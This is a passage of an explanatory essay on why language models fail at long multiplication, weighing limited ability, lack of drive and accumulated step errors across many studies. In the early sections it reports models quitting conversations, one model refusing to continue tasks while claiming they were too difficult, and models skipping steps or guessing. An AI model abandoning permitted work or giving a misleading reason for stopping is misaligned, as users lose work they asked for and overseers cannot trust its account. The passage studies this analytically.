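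Another kind of experiment lets a model leave the conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) gave models three ways to do this: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question about whether they wanted to continue. In continuations of real conversations, three openly available models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high, because the earlier replies came from other models, which may have raised the rate up to fourfold, and the direct question produced false positives in 22% of cases. Ensign and colleagues adjusted for both and estimated a range of 0.06% to 7%.

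Ensign and colleagues list situations in which models leave, including abuse, harmful requests, disgusting subjects and the model's own errors. They describe the list as incomplete, and it doesn't include tedious work. The closest entry is a user who keeps repeating the same request, often after a refusal, but that concerns the user's insistence, not the length of the task. They built a test set from the list, in which 1,460 of the 1,630 prompts concern harm. We can't tell from the list or the test set whether a model would abandon a 481-step calculation.

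Anthropic reports task preferences in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each new Claude model. In 2025, Claude Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, and it weakly preferred easier tasks to harder ones. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview tended to prefer harder tasks. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the findings on that model, describes a comparison of pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. Mythos Preview had the highest correlation between preference and difficulty of all the models tested, and it was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that call for independent work.

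A model that prefers difficult tasks may not be willing to do long ones. Long multiplication consists of hundreds of easy steps, so a model could favour hard problems and still avoid it. As Wang and colleagues note, the system cards for Claude 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview report preferences on only five dimensions, which don't include tedium: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

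Later cards come somewhat closer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 prefers more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 does, though this doesn't show how either model ranks repetitive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes nearly all the negative emotion the model expresses in ordinary use to failing at a task, which fits an aversion to failure at least as well as an aversion to boredom. *Section 5*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, mentions several cases in which that model refused to continue a task, claiming it was difficult. If the model prefers difficult tasks, its stated reason for stopping is puzzling, and its preferences in a choice experiment may not reliably predict its persistence.

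### The word "motivation"

In the minimal sense, a model's motivation to multiply is its drive to multiply. People usually mean more than that by "motivation", and critics object to the extra meaning.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such language without appealing to feelings. He argued that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so lets us predict its behaviour reliably, and called this approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. On this view, a model has an aversion to tedious work if assuming one predicts its behaviour well. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in a similarly modest way and take no position on whether models have experiences.

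The critic has a simpler explanation based on answer length. A model that tends to end its answers after about 2,000 tokens would easily finish a three-digit multiplication but stop or guess partway through a 13-digit one. That tendency explains both results without assuming that the model wants to avoid work.

To tell whether a model has a motive to avoid the work or only a habit of ending answers at a certain length, we can ask whether its behaviour responds to reasons and changes form with the circumstances. Someone who hates washing up may use paper plates, eat out or leave the dishes to a flatmate, but will probably wash them before guests arrive. A model with a comparable motive would choose the shorter list when offered a choice, use a calculator if it had one, and decline the task when free to do so. It would also write out every row when a higher priority depended on the result.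 The habit would explain only the short answers.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against one fixed length for all tasks, because models treated tedious and creative tasks of similar length differently. More capable models were more averse to tedious tasks, yet when given free time they made more tool calls and possibly wrote longer essays. The critic can reply that the habit varies with the type of task, which may be true and still requires no motive. But the explanation then needs a separate length for each type, so it is no longer much simpler than the one it was meant to replace, and it makes no prediction about a new type of task.

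Evidence on incentives is mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. They then promised a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since text written with a direct appeal for effort in the prompt beat text written without it in 76.8% of comparisons.

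This counts against interpreting the rankings as motives. It counts less against the idea that models are averse to tedious work, because a model might avoid a kind of work without responding to promised rewards. The rankings also came from hypothetical choices, whereas Wang and colleagues made models do the task they chose.

In a small exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. All the models tried harder for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient, and in that condition 68% of Gemini's runs were still going at the limit of 300 turns. The work was identical each time, so a fixed habit of stopping after a certain length can't explain the difference,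 though a habit that depends on the prompt's wording could. Repeating a failed command is also not much like keeping track of carries through hundreds of steps.

For long multiplication, the remedy depends on why the model avoids the work. If it has something like a motive, raising the stakes should make it do the full calculation, even if the prompt doesn't mention effort or method. If it has a habit, raising the stakes should make no difference unless the description of the stakes happens to resemble the cues that preceded long working in its training. An instruction to carry out every step could succeed in either case, so we can't tell from o3-mini's second reply whether its first came from a motive or a habit.

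## Multiplying without written steps

Telling a model to carry out every step can help only if it has room to write the steps down. Otherwise it has to give the product directly, and failure at this is the clearest candidate for missing ability. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer makes one pass through the same layers for each token, however hard the problem is. A model that writes an eight-digit product one digit at a time therefore makes eight passes, and an instruction to try harder doesn't add layers to any of them.

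### Why the middle digits are hardest

The product of 2365 and 4374 is 10,344,510. Long multiplication works row by row, but we can also add the same digit products column by column. For each digit of the answer, we add the digit products that belong in its column and the carry from the column to the right, then write down the last digit of the total and carry the rest.

| Place | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
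|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5×4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Tens | 5×7, 6×4 | 59 | 2 | 61 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5×3, 6×7, 3×4 | 69 | 6 | 75 | 5 |
| Thousands | 5×4, 6×3, 3×7, 2×4 | 67 | 7 | 74 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 6×4, 3×3, 2×7 | 47 | 7 | 54 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×4, 2×3 | 18 | 5 | 23 | 3 |
| Millions | 2×4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We write the digits of the two factors, from right to left, as *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on. The total in column *k* is the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from column *k* − 1. The product's digit in column *k* is the remainder when we divide that total by 10, and the new carry is the whole-number part of the quotient.

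When we multiply two four-digit numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on one digit product. The thousands digit depends on ten, four in its own column and six that determine the carry. The leading digit depends on all 16, but we can usually estimate it by rounding. Rounding the factors to 2400 and 4400, for example, gives 10,560,000, which already has the right first two digits. A middle digit is harder because it depends on too many products to get from one or two of them, and rounding changes it.

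Estimating can get even the leading digit wrong. The square of 3162 is 9,998,244 and the square of 3163 is 10,004,569, so adding 1 to each factor changes the leading digit from 9 to 1. Such cases are rare, so a model that ignores them can still get most leading digits right.

### How standard training gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer transformer on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit problems and tested it on 1,000 others. In the standard version, each training example contained only the two factors and the product. The numbers were written with the ones digit first, so the model didn't have to produce the leading digit first. It still got only about 1% of the products right. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer model did no better.

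The model got about 81% of the individual digits right. It learned the units, tens and leading digits almost immediately and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the predictions.

The same two-layer network learned the task with a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). At first, each training example includes the full working: the partial product for each digit and the running total of the rows. Each round of training removes eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the factors and the product are left. The network gradually has to do internally what it can no longer write. After 13 rounds, it got all 1,000 test products right without writing any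 working.

Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network does this. A transformer's attention heads let the computation at one position in the text draw on other positions. In the first layer, each head draws on one pair of digits, one from each factor, which is enough to represent their product. The network stores that product at the position where it computed it. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieve the necessary products from those positions.

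To compute the hundreds digit of 2365 × 4374, the network needs 3×4, 6×7 and 5×3 for the column itself, and 6×4 and 5×7 for most of the carry. On average over 1,000 problems, the network stores these products at tokens already in the text: the one corresponding to 3×4 at the units digit of the second factor, those corresponding to 6×7 and 5×3 at that factor's hundreds digit, and the two for the carry at the first digit of the answer.

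Two checks support this account. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor, the successful model's predictions changed for the digits that should depend on it, but the standard model missed several of the dependencies for the middle digits. They could also read the column totals much more accurately from the successful model's internal values than from the standard model's. So the standard model seems to lack the intermediate quantities, rather than having them and failing to use them.

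Bai and colleagues therefore tried a simpler remedy. They kept the examples without working but also trained part of the second layer to predict the column total, which they call a running sum, at each digit of the answer. The two-layer model then reached 99%. It learned the digits from the outside in, ending with the hundred-thousands digit. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this training objective is specific to multiplication.

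Their claim that larger models don't help is less secure. It rests on one 12-layer model, and they cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, far above 1%. Changing how the digits are written can also help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers on problems of the same size and raised accuracy from 1% to 89% by putting spaces between the digits, probably because each space gives the network another position at which to compute. Here too, the middle digits were learned last, and nearly all the remaining errors were off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

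### The first digit and the last

Before these experiments, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, had studied Mistral-7B and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, all models with general training. Each prompt contained two solved multiplications and a new one to answer directly. The researchers averaged the models' confidence in the correct digit over repeated runs, switching off random parts of the network in each run. These figures are not accuracy scores, and each covers only ten problems.

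| Five digits by five digits | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

When asked for 592 × 392 = 232,064, the Llama models confidently gave the first digit but produced the final 4 in only about 20% of samples. One would expect the last digit to be easier, since it follows from 2 × 2 alone, while the first can depend on the whole calculation. Gambardella and colleagues think the models are probably, in effect, rounding the problem to 600 × 400.

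Oddly, the earlier digits help with the last digit, even though it doesn't depend on them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that wrong earlier digits may change the network's internal state in a way that makes further wrong digits more likely. Some of the errors may just be about length. At the last place of 592 × 392, the Llama models' most common output was to end the answer, which left it one digit short.

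The units digit isn't inherently hard for a transformer, since the models Bai and colleagues trained learned it before the other digits. But those models also wrote the units digit first and were trained only on multiplication. Gambardella and colleagues also thought that models of this kind most likely can't compute the first digit in general without splitting the problem into steps. The later experiments show that a network can learn to do the whole calculation without written steps, at least for four-digit numbers.

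### What a fixed number of layers can represent

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply integers of any given length *n*. The precision of the network's internal numbers must grow with the logarithm of *n*, and its width, the number of values it keeps for each token, may have to grow as some power of *n*. The number of layers can stay the same because the digit products don't depend on one another, so a wide network can compute them in parallel, and known circuit designs handle the carries in parallel too.

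The theorem doesn't imply that any particular model can multiply numbers of every length, because a real model's width is fixed. It also proves only that suitable parameters exist. Training, which starts from random parameters and changes them a little at a time to reduce the error, may never reach them. For example, the successful versions of the two-layer model prove that its architecture can represent four-digit multiplication, but standard training doesn't produce parameters that do this.

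A two-layer network can combine sixteen digit products, so limited depth, a common explanation for failures at multiplication, is unlikely to be the sole cause. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that splits 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40, writes them out, and then has to add them all at once. It got the digit products and the zeros right but answered 43,992 instead of 42,269, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication overall. Zhang's ten-digit problems failed at much the same step, with correct rows but a wrong sum. The 2026 paper attributes its model's failure to depth and claims that adding as many as nine numbers at once is too much for six layers. That may be true of this model as trained.

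Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication only looks hard because of how we lay it out. In a line of text, a middle digit of the product depends on digits scattered across both factors. Wei instead arranges the products of binary digits in a grid, where every step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

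However, the network starts with a grid that already contains all the digit products, and it applies its rule about *n* + 2 times for numbers with *n* binary digits rather than multiplying in a single pass. Wei also tried transformers on the grid. They learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. The experiment does show that each step is very simple if a system can take as many steps as it needs, which writing allows a language model to do.

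### Frontier models that answer at once

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on 500 multiplications with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, some of them decimals. The prompt asked for only the answer, without steps or tools, but the amount of reasoning a model could write before replying varied. Five of the models have results for both the least and the most reasoning. In these results, an answer counts as right only if it matches exactly.

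| Model | Right with little or no reasoning | Average tokens | Right with maximum reasoning | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 22 | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 12 | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 101 | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 22 | 27.8% | 13,698 |

The few correct answers behind the low scores probably came from the shorter problems. Kreitner and colleagues spread the combined length of the two factors evenly from two digits to 30 or so, so the factors had six digits or fewer in total in roughly one problem in six. A model that got only those problems right would score about as well as GPT-5 did with minimal reasoning. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier experiments on small models.

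GPT-5's wrong answers at that setting were still fairly good estimates. Kreitner and colleagues also measured how many leading digits were correct before the first error, which works out to an average of about three out of 15 when exact answers are excluded. With little or no reasoning, the models got 50% to 82% of additions and subtractions right, compared with 14% to 23% of multiplications.

The researchers couldn't see whether the proprietary models used a calculator, so they treated those scores as upper bounds. This is less of a concern for GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters are public. It got 87.2% of the products right with maximum reasoning, using only 1,820 tokens on average. All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may be better at answering immediately.

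Better training could certainly improve how well models multiply without written steps. In the same study, Kreitner and colleagues built a six-layer model with 117 million parameters that reads and writes each number as a single token containing its binary form. It got 97.8% of products right without any reasoning, the same score that GPT-5 needed thousands of tokens to reach. An otherwise similar model with one token per digit got 78.4%, and one with ordinary number tokens got 29.0%. When the researchers stopped ordering the training problems from easy to hard, the binary model's score for correct leading digits fell from 0.99 to 0.39. These small models trained on huge numbers of arithmetic problems, so their scores show what specialised training makes possible in a single pass, rather than what general-purpose models have already learned.

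In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai and colleagues tested networks that had to answer without written steps. They note that some recent proprietary models do solve multi-digit multiplication, possibly with tools, so the title doesn't mean that current models can't multiply at all. GPT-5's first score alone would suggest that it can't multiply, but its second suggests that it can.

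### Where drive comes in

Kreitner and colleagues chose the minimal setting and told GPT-5 not to show any steps, so the 14.2% score measures its ability under those conditions and isn't evidence that it lacks drive. Urging the model to try harder would change the prompt but wouldn't give it a longer calculation. If the score did go up, it would most likely be because the model had written out some steps anyway.

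When a model is free to write out steps but answers immediately, limited ability and a lack of drive may both contribute to a wrong answer. Suppose o3-mini guessed the 13-digit product in the forum exchange without working it out. The limits of a single pass would explain why the answer was wrong, and a lack of drive could explain why the model relied on a single pass. Writing out the steps makes the full procedure possible, although errors can build up over a long calculation.

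The working can also be short. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) used a format that takes seventy tokens for a five-digit multiplication, or about one for each of the 65 steps counted earlier. So a model that skips the working on a problem of that size saves very few tokens.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how a model might learn the procedure without normally using it. The researchers trained models on multiplication problems, some with the full working of the school method and the rest with only the answer. When 10% or 25% of the examples included the working, accuracy stayed near 0% throughout this training, but it reached 100% after reinforcement learning.

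The paper describes the ability as almost absent before reinforcement learning, but the researchers measured accuracy by taking the most likely token at every step. With a model trained mostly on bare answers, this method produces a bare answer, which is usually wrong. In the formula *a* × *r*, *a* may have been near zero while *r* was already high. Sampling replies at random can separate the two, because some replies will contain the working, and the share of those that end in the right product estimates *r*.

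## Errors that build up over written steps

A model that writes out its working doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one pass, but it does have to get every written step right. The simplest explanation for failure is that it sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose the model's per-step accuracy, the probability *p* that it gets a step right given that the earlier steps were right, is constant. If it never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *pⁿ*.

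Multiplying two 12-digit numbers takes up to 408 steps by the earlier count, so 400 steps is a realistic length. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 400 correctly about 2% of the time. With a per-step accuracy of 99.9%, it would succeed 67% of the time, and with 99.99%, 96% of the time.

The execution horizon is the number of steps *n* a model can complete without error at a given success rate *s*. If each step is independently correct with probability *p*, then *pⁿ* = *s*, so *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

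| Per-step accuracy | Success over 400 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Longest product within that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | about 69 steps | 5 digits by 5 |
| 99.9% | 67% | about 693 steps | 15 digits by 15 |
| 99.99% | 96% | about 6,931 steps | 48 digits by 48 |

When *p*, the chance of getting each step right, is close to 1, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error) is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*). A model that makes errors a tenth as often can therefore complete ten times as many steps. In long multiplication, that lets it handle numbers only about three times as long, because the number of steps grows with the square of the number of digits. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. A rise in *p* from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely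 show on a test of single steps.

The formula doesn't define a step. Adding nine numbers at once is one step with a low *p*, while adding them in pairs takes more steps, each with a higher *p*. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, a very small model's accuracy at single-digit division rose from 4% to 86.7% after its training examples switched from guessing large parts of the quotient to working digit by digit. The order of the training material also changed, so the smaller steps may not explain the whole improvement.

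### What slips alone would look like

If models fail only because they occasionally slip at a step, their success rate should fall smoothly as tasks get longer, because each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. A model should still write the procedure out to the end, so the length of its working should grow in proportion to the task. First mistakes should be spread across the steps, because a model that reaches step 300 without a mistake is no more likely to slip there than it was at step 3. Encouragement should help only if it makes the model more accurate at each step.

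The falling curve is the weakest evidence of these, because quitting can produce the same curve as making mistakes. A model that never makes a mistake but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting after each step would correctly complete 400 steps 67% of the time. Its curve would be identical to that of a model that never quits but makes a mistake once in a thousand steps. Only the written steps would show the difference, since the first model's failures would be unfinished calculations and the second's would be full-length calculations with a wrong digit.

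The formula can also show that slips are an unlikely explanation for a particular failure. In the test by Balter and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got half of the typed problems wrong at just over four digits, a length that takes a little over 40 steps. If the model had worked through every step, it would have had to slip about once in every 60, on sums no harder than seven times four plus two. It seems more likely that it didn't write out every step.

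### Following a plan someone else has made

A model could also fail a long task because it lacks the procedure. Sinha and colleagues ruled this out by giving models both the plan and the facts. Each prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99, such as 88 for "alarm", −31 for "coach" and −64 for "doubt". The model receives one word per turn, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. With those three words, the total goes from 88 to 57 to −7.

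Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, by telling them to give only the total, without written working. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

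So *p* was not constant. The models were nearly perfect at looking up a word or adding two numbers when either was the whole task, even over many turns, so the single operations weren't the problem either. They did somewhat worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, and much worse when they also had to look the numbers up. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task doesn't require more knowledge.

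Lack of drive is a poor explanation for these failures. Turn 15 requires exactly as much work as turn 1, and a model that answers with a single number has no steps to leave out. Qwen3-8B often wrote more than it was asked to, putting sums such as 39 + 51 = 90 in the answer space. The researchers marked these as errors because they had forbidden it to show its working.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models all the words at once and searched for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, no model managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled over 100. The formula converts the results for four other reasoning models into slip rates.

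| Model | Steps at 80% success | Slip rate implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models date from 2025, and their successors probably have longer horizons. Each result rests on only 20 to 50 lists. The score also counts only the final total, so a model that estimated or stopped early would get a short horizon even if it made no errors in the steps it carried out.

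GPT-5's rate of one slip in 9,750 steps does predict its score surprisingly well on a different task, the multiplication test by Kreitner and colleagues. The average problem in that test took about 230 steps, if the two factors in each problem had equal lengths. At that slip rate, GPT-5 would get 97.7% of the problems right, and it scored 97.8% with maximum reasoning. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the steps in the two tasks aren't equally hard and GPT-5 may have used a calculator for the products. Still, slips at this rate would be enough to explain all of its errors on that test, even if it never skipped the work.

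### How one mistake affects the next

Accuracy in the one-word-per-turn experiment could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it filled up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

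With a flawless history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding mistakes to the history lowered accuracy further, and larger model size didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past mistakes self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text predicts more mistakes after a record full of them.

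Qwen3's reasoning mode removed the effect. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the earlier mistakes may have had little influence because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and the model's new reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

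In exact multiplication, self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of an error-free calculation, because the model has no mistakes to imitate until it makes its first. That mistake already makes the product wrong, and self-conditioning can then only make recovery less likely. It also makes mistakes cluster after the first one, and a reader who counts them along the working could easily take the pattern for fading effort.

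Recovery depends on whether the model checks what it has written. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process or Result?* by tampering with a model's notes. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly worked out that 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 is 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of the result in its notes, turning 388 into 389, then gave the notes back to the model as its previous thoughts, along with the original question. In its new reply, R1 set out the last addition correctly, as 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but wrote the altered total underneath.

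Cui and colleagues altered digits in the notes given to several models and scored how far the models adopted them. When one digit was altered, a score of 1 means the model adopted it and 0.5 means it gave the correct digit. On multiplication tests with one to six altered digits, R1 and o3-mini averaged 0.75 and OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.58. Models noticed larger changes more often. Telling R1 outright that the notes were wrong lowered its score only to 0.58. The tests were small because the researchers read the replies by hand, and all the models are now old.

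The altered notes also made the models work less. In one example with two altered digits, o3-mini used 6 seconds and 167 tokens to reply, compared with 18 seconds and 255 tokens on the plain question, and it confirmed the result with a quick estimate. Cui and colleagues describe this behaviour as slack and impatient. A more charitable reading is that the model didn't redo the calculation because it already had a finished answer that appeared to be its own.

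Either way, the example makes it harder to separate ability from drive. A model's slip rate depends on its ability, but a slip ruins the answer only if it goes uncaught, and catching it takes extra steps that the model may not take. More checking doesn't always help, though. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

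### Skipped steps and missing answers

Some failures on long procedures don't look like slips. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models 55,000 arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts from two numbers, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. In one five-step example, the inputs are 8 and 7. The first step adds them to get 15, and the second subtracts 7 to get 8. The third and fourth each subtract 7 from that 8 to get 1, and the fifth adds 7 to the third step's result to get 8.

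Averaged over all models, the first answer was right 63% of the time on 5-step procedures and 20% of the time on 95-step ones. If every model had the same constant *p*, 63% after five steps would imply a *p* of about 0.91, and almost no 95-step procedure would succeed. The slip explanation can still hold, because the average combines models as different as Mistral-7B, which got 1.5% right overall, and GPT-OSS-120B, which got 60%. The weakest models fail even on the shortest procedures and the strongest still succeed on many of the longest, so the average falls more slowly than any single model's score would with a constant *p*.

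The steps also vary in difficulty. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on procedures that used only addition or only subtraction than on those that used only multiplication or only division. Repeated multiplication can produce numbers with up to 191 digits, so the later steps are much harder than the earlier ones. Accuracy was also about 24 points lower when a step could draw on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent result. Long multiplication similarly relies on earlier results, since a model adding up the rows of a 13-digit product has to use a first row it finished 300 steps earlier.

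All of this is consistent with slips if *p* varies, but the missing answers are not. The share of replies with a readable final answer was about 25 points lower at 95 steps than at 5, whereas a model that only slips would still give an answer, even if it was wrong. Missing answers account for at most 25 of the 43 points by which accuracy fell, even if every one of those replies would otherwise have been right.

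Panda and colleagues also counted the numbered steps that each model wrote and compared the count with the number in the procedure. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's replies with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points, while the share with too few rose by 45.8 and the share with too many rose by 11.2. Skipping increased in all 15 models, by 2.7 to 53.8 points. Their table subtracts the value at 95 steps from the value at 5, so a minus sign in the column for skipped steps means that skipping became more common, as their text also says.

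The number of missing steps is a poor measure of whether a model lacks drive, even if it rises as the task gets longer. The count relies on the word "Step" followed by a number, so it misses working in any other format. GPT-OSS-120B often gave its answer with no visible steps, yet it was the most accurate model in the study. Some steps also don't affect the result. In the example with 8 and 7, nothing uses the fourth step, so a model could skip it and still be right.

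The prompt is also partly to blame, because it instructs the model to show all intermediate steps clearly but also to output only the final answer between two tags. A model that skips the working is following the second instruction.

Missing answers are just as ambiguous, because a model may have stopped partway or kept writing without reaching an answer. Panda and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, and when a model reached that limit without a correct answer, they ran it again with the most text it could handle. A reply that still ran out of room would not count as giving up. Sorting the replies without answers by length would show how many ended well before the limit.

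Panda and colleagues say they aimed to describe how accuracy changes with complexity, not to establish what causes the decline. In one caption, however, they attribute the errors on long procedures mainly to incomplete execution rather than wrong arithmetic. Their counts can't show that, since the same reply may skip a step and get a sum wrong. They tested no commercial frontier model, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

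### Trying the same problem again

If slips are random, a model that fails once may succeed on another try. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, in base 10 and also in base 7. In base 7 the places stand for ones, sevens and forty-nines, so five times six is still thirty but we write it as 42. Long multiplication works the same way in both bases and takes the same number of steps for the same number of digits. A model has seen far less of the base-7 multiplication table, though, so its per-step accuracy should be lower. (It could also convert the numbers to base 10 and back, which would add steps.)

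The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts. In base-7 multiplication they left an average of 40% of the problems unsolved, the highest share of the four kinds of problem. The unsolved share for base-10 multiplication was between these two. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 14% of six-digit base-7 products right on its first attempt, but it solved 84% of them at least once in 32 attempts.

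The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved none of the base-7 products with seven or more digits. Occasional errors over many steps could explain this without a complete lack of ability. A seven-digit product takes up to 133 steps, and a model that makes an error once in every 20 steps would get about one in a thousand right. At that rate, zero successes in the study's 1,600 attempts at that length would not be very surprising.

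The formula also fits a failure that looks sudden. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B left 6% of three-digit base-7 products unsolved after 32 attempts, but 74% of four-digit ones. If all products of the same length are equally hard, the model must succeed on about 8.4% of its three-digit attempts to leave 6% unsolved. A three-digit product takes 21 steps, so this implies a per-step accuracy of about 89%. Over the 40 steps of a four-digit product, the same accuracy gives a success rate of 0.9% per attempt and leaves 75% of the problems unsolved. The apparently sudden failure is then an ordinary decline in success rate as the number of steps grows, made steeper by the repeated attempts.

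This result comes from one model at two lengths, and the assumption of equal difficulty doesn't always hold. If the 14-billion-parameter model had a 14% chance of solving each six-digit product on every attempt, it would have solved 99% of them in 32 attempts, not 84%. Either some products were harder than others or the first-attempt score, which comes from just 50 problems, was slightly high by chance.

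Repeated attempts show that a model can sometimes complete a calculation, but they don't show why it usually fails. The failures could be slips or quick estimates, as in the earlier case of a model that multiplies correctly in one of 32 replies. Some attempts may have failed only because they reached the study's limit of 10,240 tokens. A low success rate might also lead a model not to start the calculation.

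### A million moves, one at a time

Repeating a whole calculation means redoing steps that were already right. An outside program can instead have the model repeat each step until the result is probably right, then move on. In 2025 Meyerson and colleagues used this method, in a system called MAKER, on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of *d* discs takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575.

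If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its probability of completing the roughly one million moves for 20 discs by itself has more than 4,500 zeros after the decimal point. To have even a 50% chance, it would have to average less than one error per 1.5 million moves. The solution would also be too long to write out. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, estimate about 12 tokens per move, or 12.6 million for 20 discs, which is about 100 times an output limit of 128,000 tokens.

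MAKER's program splits the puzzle into single moves and asks for each one several times. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, it accepts an answer once that answer leads every other by a set number of votes. Suppose each vote is independently right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. With a required lead of four votes, the program accepts a wrong answer about once in 100 million moves. It then solves the whole puzzle about 99% of the time, using just over four votes per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only a few more votes per move.

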